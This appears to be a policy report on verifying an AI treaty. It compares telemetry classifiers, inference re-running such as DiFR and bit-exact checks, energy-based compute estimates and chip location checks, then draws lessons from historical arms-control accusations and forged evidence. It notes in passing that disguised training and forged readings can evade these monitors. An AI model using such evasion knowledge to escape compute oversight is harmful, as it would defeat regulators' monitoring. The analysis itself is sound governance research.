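*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that detects training from readings NVIDIA chips already report, such as power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of these readings once a second during about 1,400 runs on nine chip models, in machines with up to eight chips. The classifier caught 98.9% of training and had a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, apparently per 30-second window. If so, a chip doing only lawful work would produce about 88 flags a day.

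They also report a precision of 97.4%, meaning that about 97 in 100 alarms were true, but more than 60% of the runs in their collection were training. Using the formula in the last section, about 25% of alarms would be true if only one window in 100 came from undeclared training, and about 3% if one in 1,000 did.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier made no errors on undisguised work run on chip models it had been trained on. The 3.06% figure comes from the whole collection, which included 421 runs of deliberately disguised training. The difference may arise because, as the classifier learns to recognise more kinds of disguised training, more lawful work may resemble one of them. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a verifier can move the threshold without retraining the classifier, and that a regulator and a cloud company would probably choose different thresholds.

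They also tried a cruder test, which measures only how much arithmetic a program does for each piece of data it fetches from memory. Of 286 lawful set-ups on one chip model, including image recognition and language models reading prompts, 101 fell in the range typical of training, so a treaty that relied on this test would wrongly flag about a third of the set-ups. The full classifier does much better because it also uses the pattern of readings over time. But Rahman and Tajdari did not test routine data processing or inference for many users at once, which is how commercial chatbots normally run. Both papers also assume that the readings are genuine, and forged readings are a separate problem.

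Errors in the chips' own instruments seem to matter less than lawful work that resembles training. On a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the chip's reported power with a meter at the wall socket. For undisguised work, each extra watt the chip reported corresponded to about 0.97 extra watts at the wall, although single readings typically differed from the fitted line by 38 watts. Both methods look at patterns rather than exact values, so errors of this size should not matter much, but they matter more when a verifier uses energy to estimate the amount of computation.

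### Re-running declared work

A verifier could re-run a sample of the work an operator declares instead of guessing from power readings. If a company reports that it used its chips for a day to answer questions with a particular model, the verifier can run some of the same questions through the same model and compare the answers.

Honest re-runs often give different answers, however. Chips keep only a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 from left to right, because 100.4 rounds back to 100 each time. Adding the two small numbers first gives 101. A language model does billions of such sums, and their order depends on the type of chip, the software version and how many requests the chip handles at once. The differences are usually tiny, but they occasionally change which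 of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the answer can then change too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of the same input through the same software produced 80 different outputs.

Their method, DiFR, sets a tolerance for these differences. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and normally picks each one partly at random. If the verifier uses the same random numbers as the operator, it should nearly always pick the same token, and in tests more than 98% matched. Where the choices differ, DiFR scores how strongly the verifier's copy of the model preferred its own token. Rounding changes the choice only when two tokens are nearly tied, so it produces small scores, while a cheaper or altered model produces larger ones. The verifier averages the scores over hundreds or thousands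 of tokens and raises an alarm if the average passes a threshold. To choose the threshold, the researchers ran the model on set-ups they accepted as honest, with different chips and different ways of dividing the work among them.

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, DiFR could detect almost perfectly within 300 tokens whether an operator had substituted a heavily compressed version of the model. Smaller changes took thousands of tokens to detect.

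The tolerance depends on which set-ups count as honest. Running one of the three models, Qwen3-30B, through a widely used library from the company Hugging Face gave differences about as large as those from one of the deliberate misconfigurations. Karvonen and colleagues left the library out of their main set of honest runs, but they let the user decide whether to include it. If a verifier also left it out, an operator that lawfully used the library could fail the test. Including it would widen the tolerance and let some real changes pass. Treaty negotiators would have to list the software they accept and update the list whenever that software changed.

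Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that most of these differences are not random. In tests on several NVIDIA chips, repeated runs gave results identical to the last bit when the chip type, software versions, model, division of work and number of simultaneous requests stayed the same. The exceptions came from a few routines in which parallel processes add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Given the right records, a verifier could reproduce the operator's result exactly. The verifier would not need the same chips, because Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step. In one check on a small model, the program matched all 71 million intermediate numbers.

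Exact re-running would make the tolerance unnecessary and remove rounding as a cause of false alarms. Any mismatch would then mean that the operator had not done the declared work or that the records were wrong, and record-keeping errors would become the main worry. In one of Cankaya's comparisons, moving to a newer version of NVIDIA's software changed the model's internal values by 1–5%, so an operator that forgot to log an update could fail the check on every sample.

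Cankaya calculates that if an operator misreports one record in 1,000, a check of 3,200 records has a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported record. The check would be equally likely to flag an honest operator whose logging software garbles one record in 1,000. A treaty that used exact re-running would therefore need to allow some rate of mismatches. Otherwise, an automatic trigger would penalize logging errors as reliably as deliberate misreporting.

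Neither method has been shown to work for training. Cankaya tested only inference and notes that training uses additional routines in which the order of additions can vary. Deterministic substitutes exist, and Cankaya says the developers of the most advanced models already prefer them.

### Estimating computation against a threshold

Many proposals apply only to training runs above a certain amount of computation. A US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025, for example, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The simplest way to estimate a run's computation is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. But a chip's speed depends on how precisely it stores numbers. The A100 chip's published peak is 19.5 trillion operations per second in a 32-bit format and 624 trillion in an 8-bit format, 32 times as many.

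The ten thousand chips in the false-positive example ran for two weeks without records. If they were A100s at full speed, they did about 2 × 10^23 operations in the 32-bit format or 8 × 10^24 in the 8-bit one. If the treaty's limit were 10^24, the site would be far above or far below it depending on the assumed number format. Counting every operation equally makes this worse. Inference often uses low-precision formats, so a busy chatbot service could exceed a limit meant for training.

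A verifier could instead estimate computation from energy use, since every operation uses energy. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used an A100 chip's own energy counter to measure the energy per operation for 60 combinations of number format, data and memory use. It varied about 25-fold, from 0.79 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, mostly because of the number format. Within the common 16-bit format alone, it still varied twofold, from 1.10 to 2.19 trillionths of a joule, mainly because some numbers take more energy to multiply than others.

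Suppose a verifier knows that a run used the 16-bit format and divides its energy by a middle value of 1.55 to estimate its size. A run with the data that uses the most energy would look 41% larger than it was, so an honest developer could trigger an alarm with any run above about 71% of the limit. A run with the data that uses the least energy could exceed the limit by 41% without an alarm. If the verifier did not know the format, an honest run at a fifth of the limit could look like a violation.

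The researchers' own test is much more lenient. It raises an alarm only if the total energy exceeds the most that the declared work could have used, so an honest operator should almost never trigger it. But it can miss a lot of undeclared work, in the worst case an amount equal to 116% of the chip's capacity in the declared format. If the verifier could also re-run the declared work under the same conditions, and some other restrictions applied, that figure would fall to about 6%.

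Even this test could raise a false alarm if the measured range were too narrow. The A100 measurements used calculations that keep the chip's arithmetic units busy. Programs that spend most of their time fetching data from memory use more energy per operation, and Kimpson and colleagues expect that part of the range to change substantially with the type of work. They also assumed a 5% error in the chip's energy counter, but NVIDIA documents that figure only for much older chips.

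### Chip location

Several proposals would also check that chips are where their owners say. In one common method, a trusted server sends a chip a question that only that chip can answer and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away.

Network delays can make a chip seem farther from the server than it is, but never closer. A chip 300 kilometres away could reply in about 3 milliseconds, but if its traffic takes a detour or meets congestion, the reply may take 14 milliseconds. The slow reply does not confirm the chip's location, but it is also not evidence that the chip has moved. A chip may also not reply at all because someone has switched it off for repairs or keeps it on an isolated network for security.

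Repeating the check reduces false positives because only the fastest reply counts. If 5% of honest replies are too slow for unrelated reasons, the chance that three in a row are too slow is about one in 8,000. Repetition doesn't help if the connection is always poor, since every attempt would fail. A single failed check seems better suited to the follow-up investigation that *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends than to an automatic penalty. Passing the check also proves little about compliance. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a regulator that knows where the chips are still doesn't know what they are being used for.

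### Error rates outside the laboratory

None of the false-alarm rates above comes from a working data centre serving its own customers. The table shows the lawful activity that produced each rate.

| Method | Lawful activity tested | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power, five minutes | 200 simulated traces | 1%, set in advance |
| Facility power, one day | 2,000 simulated days | 0.15% |
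| Power of a single chip, five seconds | 420 recordings on one chip, 35 minutes in total | Between 0 and about 7.5% |
| Chip activity, 30 seconds | 537 runs on nine chip models | 3.06% |
| Re-running with a tolerance | Three models on several honest set-ups, about a million tokens each | 1%, set in advance |

The test closest to real conditions is a small case study in which Karvonen and colleagues tried DiFR on commercial services that run an open model for customers. Such a test can show that a service differs from the reference copy, but it can't establish a false-alarm rate because outsiders don't know for certain which services were running the model as advertised.

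A month-long trial at 100 real sites could be enough to show that the day-long power test's false alarm rate is under 0.1%. If a test raises no false alarms in *n* independent runs, its true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so a verifier would need about 3,000 compliant site-days without a false alarm. But false alarms can recur at the same sites, as described in the last section. In the extreme case, the trial would amount to 100 observations, one per site, and could show only that fewer than about 3% of compliant sites trip the test.

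The verifier would also need another way to know that the sites were compliant during the trial, such as on-site inspectors. It would have to repeat the trial when operators changed their chips or software. The parties could run the first trial in the opening months of an agreement, recording alarms without acting on them.

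## Ambiguous evidence in past arms control disputes

No AI agreement has produced a record of mistaken findings, but older disputes over weapons have. This section covers famous cases in which governments made accusations and later evidence helped show who was right. The cases are not a random sample, so they can show how errors arise and how officials handled them, but not how common errors are.

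Evidence can be ambiguous in three ways. A measurement may be too uncertain to show whether a state passed a limit. A rule may be unclear, so the two sides agree on the facts but not on whether they amount to a violation. Or both sides may agree that something happened, but the accused state offers an innocent explanation. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Assessing Compliance with Arms Control Treaties* (2007) similarly separates disputes about what a treaty means from disputes about evidence. Distinguishing uncertain measurements from innocent explanations also matters for automatic triggers, because a better instrument can settle an uncertain measurement but may do nothing to rule out an innocent explanation.

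### Soviet test yields

Seismologists checked the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests by measuring the magnitude of the seismic waves and converting it to explosive yield with a formula based on American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. Rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the waves' energy, while the cold, solid rock beneath the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan transmits it strongly. The same explosion therefore looks larger in Kazakhstan. American scientists had evidence of how large this error could be from 1965, when a formula based on Nevada tests put Longshot, an 80-kiloton American explosion in Alaska, at 300 kilotons.

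Seismologists can remove the error by subtracting a correction for the bias from the magnitude. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) recounts how the US government chose its correction. When the two countries began observing the limit in 1976, the Air Force's monitoring agency reported Soviet tests well above it, and the Carter administration protested privately. In 1977 the agency's scientific reviewers agreed unanimously that the formula needed a correction, but they recommended only about half of what the seismic data suggested, to be sure they did not underestimate Soviet tests. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, so half the correction leaves the square root of the original error factor. Half the correction would have reduced the Longshot estimate from 300 kilotons to about 155, still nearly twice the true yield.

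The reviewers had in effect lowered the alarm threshold, but they did so by changing a technical constant, which few politicians would notice. From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

In May 1988, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reviewed the evidence on whether Soviet nuclear tests had exceeded the 150-kiloton limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above the limit, but the same method put about as many American tests above it. Random error would produce this result, since about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons should read slightly higher. All the estimates were within the range expected if both countries had complied. In *Physics Today*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) also traced the claims of Soviet cheating to a failure to allow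 for the difference in geology between the test sites. This evidence does not prove that every Soviet test was below 150 kilotons, but understandings attached to the treaty allowed for one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year.

The accusers had two main arguments. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* contended that the Carter administration adopted the correction to avoid confronting Moscow, and so turned apparent 300-kiloton violations into lawful tests. This argument is weak because the Longshot result predated the Carter administration by more than a decade. Others pointed out that the largest explosions in Kazakhstan had grown markedly around 1978, and reasoned that if the Soviet Union had tested up to the limit before then, it must have exceeded it afterwards. The Office of Technology Assessment reported another possible explanation, that the Soviet Union had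 moved its larger tests there from the Arctic. Still, a correction made after an accusation can easily look like an excuse, and the verifier of an AI agreement would face the same suspicion if it recalibrated its power detectors after they had indicated a violation by a great power.

In 1988 the director of the US arms control agency told Congress that the United States called Soviet violations of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty likely because it could not yet verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt. This reasoning treats uncertainty about a state's compliance as evidence of a violation. The Bush administration dropped the word "likely" in February 1990, and the Senate consented to the treaty that September. Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a complete test ban had used the dispute to delay one. They were not neutral, since Paine worked for an environmental group that set up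 seismic stations near the Soviet test site, but their account of the yields agrees with that of the Office of Technology Assessment.

Officials described the seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of readings for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Even with the right correction, an automatic trigger set at a reading of 150 kilotons would have wrongly flagged about half of all tests at the 150-kiloton limit. A trigger set at 300 would have reduced these false positives to one in 40, but would have detected only about one in eight tests of 200 kilotons.

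The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that calibration with test explosions of known yield in Kazakhstan could reduce the uncertainty in yield estimates to a factor of 1.3. A threshold of 195 kilotons would then have kept the false-alarm rate at one in 40 and caught more than half of all 200-kiloton tests. The treaty's original protocol provided for an exchange of calibration data, but only after ratification, and the exchange did not take place until June 1988.

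Later that year Soviet scientists visited Nevada to watch the on-site method that the Reagan administration preferred to seismology. A shock wave crushes a cable in a hole near the bomb, and instruments calculate the yield from how fast the cable shortens. The method reportedly gave 155 to 163 kilotons for an American test that Soviet seismologists put at 140. American officials said the test was below the 150-kiloton limit and that the Soviet side had no problem with it. An automatic trigger set at that limit would have penalized the United States based on the on-site measurement.

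### Real events with innocent explanations

In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxin weapons in Southeast Asia. Hmong refugees from Laos had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that made people ill, and some had brought leaves with yellow spots. Haig's physical evidence was a leaf and stem from Cambodia in which an American laboratory had found trichothecenes, toxins made by moulds that grow on grain. A State Department report the next March attributed more than 10,000 deaths in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan to chemical and toxin attacks. If the charge was true, the Soviet Union had broken the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans toxin weapons but has no body to verify compliance.

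Other scientists then found that the spots consisted largely of pollen with the protein digested out of it. In 1983 the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues proposed that the spots were the droppings of wild honeybees, which defecate in flight in large swarms. The team was caught in a yellow shower while visiting Thailand in 1984. Chinese scientists had already traced similar showers in Jiangsu province to bees in 1977. British and US Army laboratories that tested further samples did not confirm the toxins, and American officials who re-interviewed refugees found much of the testimony unreliable.

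No formal penalty followed the "yellow rain" accusation, and the United States has never withdrawn it. A UN expert group could not reach a firm conclusion in 1982. The evidence that the spots contained toxin weapons has since been largely discredited, but some researchers still believe that an attack of some kind took place, and bee droppings explain the spots but not every illness. If a treaty had required a penalty whenever a laboratory found a banned toxin in a sample from an alleged attack, the first leaf sample would have triggered it. A rule that also required confirmation by a second laboratory and comparison samples from places with no reported attacks would probably have prevented a mistaken penalty.

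On 16 August 1997, instruments recorded a small tremor, of about magnitude 3.5, near the Russian test site on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, where American satellites had recently seen activity. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty had opened for signature the year before. American officials suspected a nuclear test and asked Moscow for an explanation, and their suspicions appeared in the press within two weeks. Seismologists placed the event under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres from the test site, and concluded that it was probably an earthquake. In early November, after a review by outside experts, the CIA said it had not been a nuclear explosion.

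Later accounts disagree about how far the accusation went. The War Zone's *U.S. Says Russia Might Be Setting Off Very Low-Yield Nuclear Weapons* says that the US government accused Russia of a violation. The Milsource's *The CTBT is in danger* (2019) says that the accusation appeared in a classified document and that the government publicly dismissed the leaked claims as false. *False accusations, undetected tests and implications* (van der Vink, Park and colleagues, 1998) says that the Clinton administration made a false accusation. Whichever account is right, the government corrected itself in about eleven weeks, before it had taken any action that was hard to undo. A trigger based on the first reports of a suspicious tremor and activity at the site would have taken effect within days. A trigger that required the tremor to be located on or near the test site, with a margin for error, would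 probably not have fired.

An innocent explanation can also be false. An anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in April 1979. The United States suspected an accident at a secret weapons laboratory, while Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Meselson, who had correctly attributed yellow rain to bees, found the meat explanation plausible in the 1980s. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible, and in 1994 Meselson's team confirmed that the victims had lived or worked downwind of the laboratory. A treaty that accepted any scientifically plausible alternative explanation as a defence would have excused this violation.

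The Deep Cuts Commission's *Preserving the moratorium on explosive nuclear weapons tests* reports that a senior State Department official made new accusations against China in February 2026, after Chinese officials had denied American hints of a secret testing programme. The Loop's *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* argues that accusers should provide evidence and be willing to accept independent scrutiny. The yellow rain and Novaya Zemlya cases support this, since outside scientists found the mistakes in both.

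### A soil sample from Khartoum

On 20 August 1998 the United States destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Khartoum, Sudan, with cruise missiles. Al-Qaeda had bombed two American embassies in East Africa thirteen days earlier, and officials said the plant was linked to Osama bin Laden and chemical weapons. Their main physical evidence was a soil sample that a CIA agent had collected near the plant in December 1997. A laboratory reported that the sample contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX.

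The soil evidence behind the 1998 US strike on the al-Shifa plant in Sudan came from one sample taken at one place, and outsiders could not check how the CIA's agent had collected and handled it. Press accounts in 1999 reported that CIA analysts had recommended taking another sample before the strike and that State Department analysts had doubted the case. American officials did not know that the plant had changed hands five months before the strike. The Treasury froze about $24 million of the new owner's money, then released it in May 1999 after he sued. A chemist working for the owner found no trace of EMPTA, a chemical used to make VX nerve agent, in new samples, but these could not show what the soil had contained ten months earlier. Senior officials, including President Clinton, continued to defend the decision. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 reported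 that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment.

Nobody has proved that the plant had no role in chemical weapons, but the evidence was far too weak to justify a missile strike. Political leaders made the decision without an automatic rule, and without the repeat test their analysts had wanted. An automatic rule might have worked better if it had required two laboratories to test parts of the same sample, as the inspectorate for the Chemical Weapons Convention does. A rule that required only a positive laboratory result would have led to the same conclusion the White House reached. Planted evidence could also have triggered such a rule, much as forged Niger documents misled some officials before the Iraq war.

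### Unclear rules and the Krasnoyarsk radar

Soviet missiles transmitted data by radio during test flights, and the United States intercepted these signals to check compliance with SALT II, a 1979 treaty limiting long-range weapons. SIPRI's *Technology and politics* explains that an understanding attached to the treaty allowed each side to encrypt the signals, except when encryption "impedes verification". The signals could reveal a missile's lifting power, which the treaty limited, but they could also help to estimate its accuracy, so a state had a legitimate reason to hide some of them. President Reagan charged the Soviet Union with violating the understanding in January 1984, although the United States had never ratified the treaty. Perfect interception would not have settled this dispute, because the parties had not agreed how much encryption was too much. An automatic trigger would have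 needed a list of the measurements that had to stay readable.

The Krasnoyarsk case began with much clearer facts. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required large radars for early warning of missile attack to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outward, so that neither side could use them to guide a nationwide missile defence. In the early 1980s the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building such a radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed, and also offered its own definition of the edge of the country.

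*Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) describes how the two countries resolved an accusation that a Soviet radar violated a treaty limiting missile defences. The United States raised the matter in the joint commission in 1983 and in a public report in 1984. The accusation also had a political use, because the Reagan administration had just announced a missile-defence programme that was incompatible with the same treaty, and a Soviet violation helped it answer critics. In 1987 three members of Congress visited the radar and reported that its location and direction broke the rules, although they largely agreed that it could not guide a missile defence. Soviet representatives later had to concede in the commission that it was poorly suited to tracking objects in space. In September 1989 President Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle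 it.

The accusation was correct, though it also served the accuser's interests. The Soviet Union had chosen the site for convenience, and the violation had little military value. An automatic trigger based on the radar's location would probably have reached the correct finding years earlier, because a satellite photograph could establish the location. But a severe penalty would have been out of proportion to the harm, and it could have endangered the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the negotiations on long-range missiles that gave Moscow a reason to concede. The same rule might also have put the United States in violation. The Soviet Union complained that new American radars in Greenland and Britain broke the treaty, and Podvig and Woolf think the complaint had some technical merit.

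Governments can also agree to ignore a breach. START, a 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, prohibited adding warheads to an existing type of missile. In 2007 Russia tested a version of its Topol-M missile with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. Podvig and Woolf write that this would normally count as a violation, arguably a militarily important one, because it let Russia keep hundreds more warheads than it otherwise could have. The United States apparently decided not to press the matter. The two sides agreed that a red-painted box on the missile's container would distinguish the new type from the old. Under an automatic rule, they would have had to formally amend the treaty or impose the penalty.

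In the later dispute over Russia's 9M729 cruise missile, the two governments disagreed even about the facts. The United States said that Russia had tested the missile beyond the permitted range from a fixed launcher and then put it on mobile launchers. Russia apparently replied that the missile in the long-range tests was a different one. Podvig and Woolf think the American evidence was probably convincing, but Washington never gave it to Russia or published it, though it showed some to its allies. An automatic trigger operated by a joint body could not use evidence that one party refused to show to that body.

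### The Vela flash and mandatory sanctions

On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite recorded a double flash of light over the ocean between South Africa and Antarctica. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere flashes twice because its shock wave briefly hides the fireball. Vela satellites had recorded about 40 double flashes before this one, all from nuclear explosions. Suspicion fell on South Africa and Israel.

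The White House asked a panel of scientists under Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to examine the signal. The relative brightness that the satellite's two light sensors recorded in the second flash did not match that of known explosions. The panel suggested that sunlight reflecting off debris near the satellite, perhaps after a tiny meteoroid had hit it, could explain the difference. In 1980 it concluded that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion, but could not rule one out. Many intelligence and weapons-laboratory analysts disagreed. In February 1980, President Carter wrote in his diary that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had conducted a test. In 2018 two researchers argued that underwater sounds and radioactive iodine in Australian sheep supported a nuclear explanation. The US government has never officially changed its position.

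A 1977 amendment to American law ended economic and military aid to countries without recognized nuclear-weapon status that detonated a nuclear device. A 1978 law ended nuclear exports to such a country once the president found that it had done so. South Africa received little American aid, but Israel was one of the largest recipients and had just signed a peace treaty with Egypt that Carter had brokered. The threat of a mandatory penalty may have influenced the result.

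The public evidence that sanctions law discouraged the Carter administration from concluding that the 1979 Vela satellite signal came from a nuclear test is weak. The review panel gave a technical reason for its doubts, and the administration had other reasons to prefer an innocent explanation. It was asking the Senate to approve SALT II, and a secret test that nobody could attribute would have raised doubts about American monitoring. An election was also approaching. Carter might have wanted to avoid a finding even without a sanctions law. The satellite signal alone would not have been enough to trigger an automatic penalty, because it did not show which country was responsible.

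Congress greatly broadened the sanctions for nuclear tests in 1994. When India and Pakistan tested weapons in May 1998, President Clinton imposed the sanctions within days. Both governments had announced their tests, so nobody had to weigh ambiguous evidence. Even so, Congress found the fixed penalty too costly, and it exempted agricultural credits in July and gave the president power to waive other sanctions in October.

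### Whether automatic penalties discourage findings

Disputes about weapons programmes and missile exports provide better evidence. A 1985 US law, the Pressler Amendment, ended most aid to Pakistan unless the president certified each year that it did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Presidents Reagan and Bush certified this from 1986 to 1989, while Pakistan was helping the United States arm Afghan fighters against the Soviet army and intelligence agencies were reporting steady progress towards a bomb. Bush refused to certify it in October 1990, the year after the Soviet army left Afghanistan. This fits the idea that officials avoided an adverse finding until they needed Pakistan's help less. But intelligence about Pakistan's programme also became more alarming in 1990, so the timing is not conclusive.

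In April 1998, while arguing against another sanctions bill, President Clinton said that automatic sanctions put enormous pressure on the executive branch to "fudge an evaluation of the facts". Two months later Gordon Oehler, who had run the CIA's Nonproliferation Center, testified to a Senate committee about Chinese missile sales to Pakistan. He said intelligence agencies were confident that China had delivered complete missiles, but the administration set the standard of proof so high that it never had to make the finding that would trigger sanctions. Both men had an interest in the argument, since Clinton wanted more discretion and Oehler was defending his analysts, but a president's admission of the pressure is still stronger evidence than an outsider's guess about motives.

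Officials also avoid findings when no automatic penalty exists, as with the RS-24 missile. Ifft, writing in 2005, described a general reluctance to face inconvenient violations, partly because governments struggle to find a response that will not make matters worse. These cases do not isolate the effect of automatic penalties because they do not allow a comparison of similar suspicions with and without them. The evidence supports the narrower claim that officials demand more proof when a finding would damage a relationship their government values. A mandatory penalty can make this damage larger and harder to avoid.

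Officials may accuse too readily when an accusation commits them to little. The charges about Soviet test yields and yellow rain required no sanctions or formal response, and they suited an administration that distrusted arms control with Moscow. In an AI agreement, a finding by the joint secretariat might suspend trade between the United States and China. Knowing this, its staff might require more evidence than the treaty does, and the agreement would then catch fewer violations than its written threshold implies. With a compliance lock, no official has to sign the finding, but the engineers who set the lock's limits could face the same pressure. Their choices could decide cases in advance, as the Air Force's reviewers did for many yield accusations when they halved the correction.

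### How political review performed

Four of the accusations above were false or rested on evidence that did not hold up: the Soviet test yields, yellow rain, the 1997 tremor and Al-Shifa. Political review stopped the error only in the 1997 case. In the other three it led to a false accusation or prolonged one, for nearly a decade in the case of the yields. American leaders were right about Krasnoyarsk and Sverdlovsk, but they chose to overlook the RS-24 and may have dismissed a real nuclear test in 1979.

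This is a poor record, but a simple automatic trigger would probably not have improved it much. All four false accusations began with a technical result that seemed strong enough at first: a yield estimate, a toxin in a leaf, a tremor in a suspicious place or a chemical in the soil. A trigger set off by that first result would have been wrong each time, including the one time that political review worked. Its clearest success would have been Krasnoyarsk, where the violation was visible by satellite and the rule was fairly precise. Most of the failures lacked an independent second test, which either a treaty or a cautious government could have required.

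The count is also biased against political review, because disputes become famous when an accusation is public and contested, while errors that officials catch privately rarely leave a public record. Podvig and Woolf credit the secret US-Soviet commissions with resolving many technical issues, and Ifft notes that the START commission issued more than 100 agreements and joint statements. Some of these issues may have been false alarms that were resolved by explanations, but outsiders cannot count them.

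Systematic reviews do not fill the gap, because they mostly cover missed violations. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the strongest verification system for each of three types of nuclear treaty had no known major failures, while some weaker ones had missed serious violations. These findings concern false negatives and do not show how often a verifier or a government accused a country that had complied.

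## Fabricated and planted evidence

Unlike the honest misreadings in the last section, planted evidence is deliberate. Someone forges it, or places it where inspectors will find it, so that an innocent party appears to have violated the treaty.

Forgers, unlike sources of noise, adapt to the rules. A cooling system that imitates the rhythm of AI training will do so whether the penalty is a warning letter or a trade embargo, but a forger chooses the victim and the moment, and studies the published test to produce evidence that passes it. Forgery also becomes more attractive as the penalty on the victim grows, so raising a penalty to deter violations can lead to more forgeries.

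A stricter threshold therefore helps much less against forgery than against noise. At the strictest setting in the earlier table, one round of tests on 200 sites with two violators raises on average 1.2 true alarms and 0.02 false ones, so 98% of alarms are true. One successful forgery adds a false alarm and lowers that share to 54%. Tightening the test further would prevent more false alarms from noise but miss more violators, and the forger could still pass it by fabricating stronger evidence. Trials of the instruments will not reveal the problem, because nobody has a reason to frame a site during a trial.

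### When framing pays

Let *s* be the chance that a forgery gets the victim punished, *G* the forger's gain from that punishment, *C* the cost of forging, *k* the chance of getting caught and *L* the penalty for it. Framing pays when:

*sG* > *C* + *kL*

The chance of success, *s*, is the chance that the forgery passes the test multiplied by the chance that punishment then follows. Suppose that *G* is 100 in arbitrary units, *C* is 5, *k* is 10% and *L* is 50, so the right-hand side is 10. If a forgery has a 20% chance of passing the test and politicians act on only 30% of findings, the expected gain is 6 and framing is not worthwhile. If punishment always follows a finding, the expected gain rises to 20 and framing becomes worthwhile.

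An automatic trigger can also let a forger benefit before anyone discovers the forgery. A competitor that loses access to its chips for a month can't recover that month, even if the verifier later apologises. But political review protects some states more than others. Officials who already suspect a government may act on a forgery almost every time, so an automatic trigger adds the most danger for states that would otherwise get the benefit of the doubt. A well-written trigger could even protect unpopular states, if it accepts only evidence that is hard to forge.

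In Daley's reference case, the obvious suspect would be the rival party. The United States or China might gain if the other's AI industry stalled, but each would also lose trade during a suspension, and exposure of the forgery could destroy an agreement it had chosen to join. A third state that wanted the two powers to fall out would have less to lose. A political group opposed to the agreement might not care which side suffered. An employee with a grievance might gain only revenge, but could forge evidence easily because employees have access to the systems and know what genuine records look like. The treaty can penalise only its members, so *L* matters mainly for the rival party. Against the others, the agreement must rely mostly on criminal law and on making forgeries hard to produce and unlikely to be accepted.

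### The Niger uranium documents

In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service sent the CIA three reports about a deal for Niger to sell uranium to Iraq. One claimed to give the exact text of an agreement for 500 tons. The claim appeared in the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, the American agencies' joint assessment of Iraq's weapons. President Bush later asked the WMD Commission to explain why that assessment was wrong. Its *Case Study* reports that an Italian journalist gave documents about the deal to the US embassy in Rome on 9 October 2002. The State Department's intelligence bureau soon told other agencies that it doubted the documents. But the CIA officers who received copies did not keep them or send them to headquarters, and the agency's weapons analysts obtained them only months later. In January 2003 the president told Congress, citing the British government,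 that Iraq had recently sought uranium in Africa.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asked Washington in December 2002 for its evidence that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger, and received it on 4 February 2003, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*. Prospect's *Niger, lies and uranium* reports that the agency's inspectors recognised the documents as fakes within a few hours. They compared the layout, contents and signatures with genuine letters from Niger's government. The forgeries had faulty letterheads and wrong official titles, cited an out-of-date law, and gave the wrong weekday for a meeting, Wednesday instead of Friday. The inspectors also heard Iraq's explanation, which included an official's visit to Niger in 1999 that might have started the story. On 7 March the IAEA's director general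 told the Security Council that the documents were "not authentic", in a statement published as *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*.

The forgery was therefore not exposed until nearly 17 months after the CIA's first report and five months after the documents reached the embassy, although a competent check took hours. Most of the delay came before anyone willing to do that check had the documents.

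Apparent confirmation from other governments made the error worse. In November 2002 a French official told the State Department that France had information about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger and regarded it as true. The Arms Control Association records that Washington learned only on 4 March 2003 that the French had relied on the same forgeries. Two supposedly separate checks had therefore shared one source of error. The WMD Commission found a similar effect inside the US government, where daily briefings gave an impression of confirmation by repeating reports from a single source.

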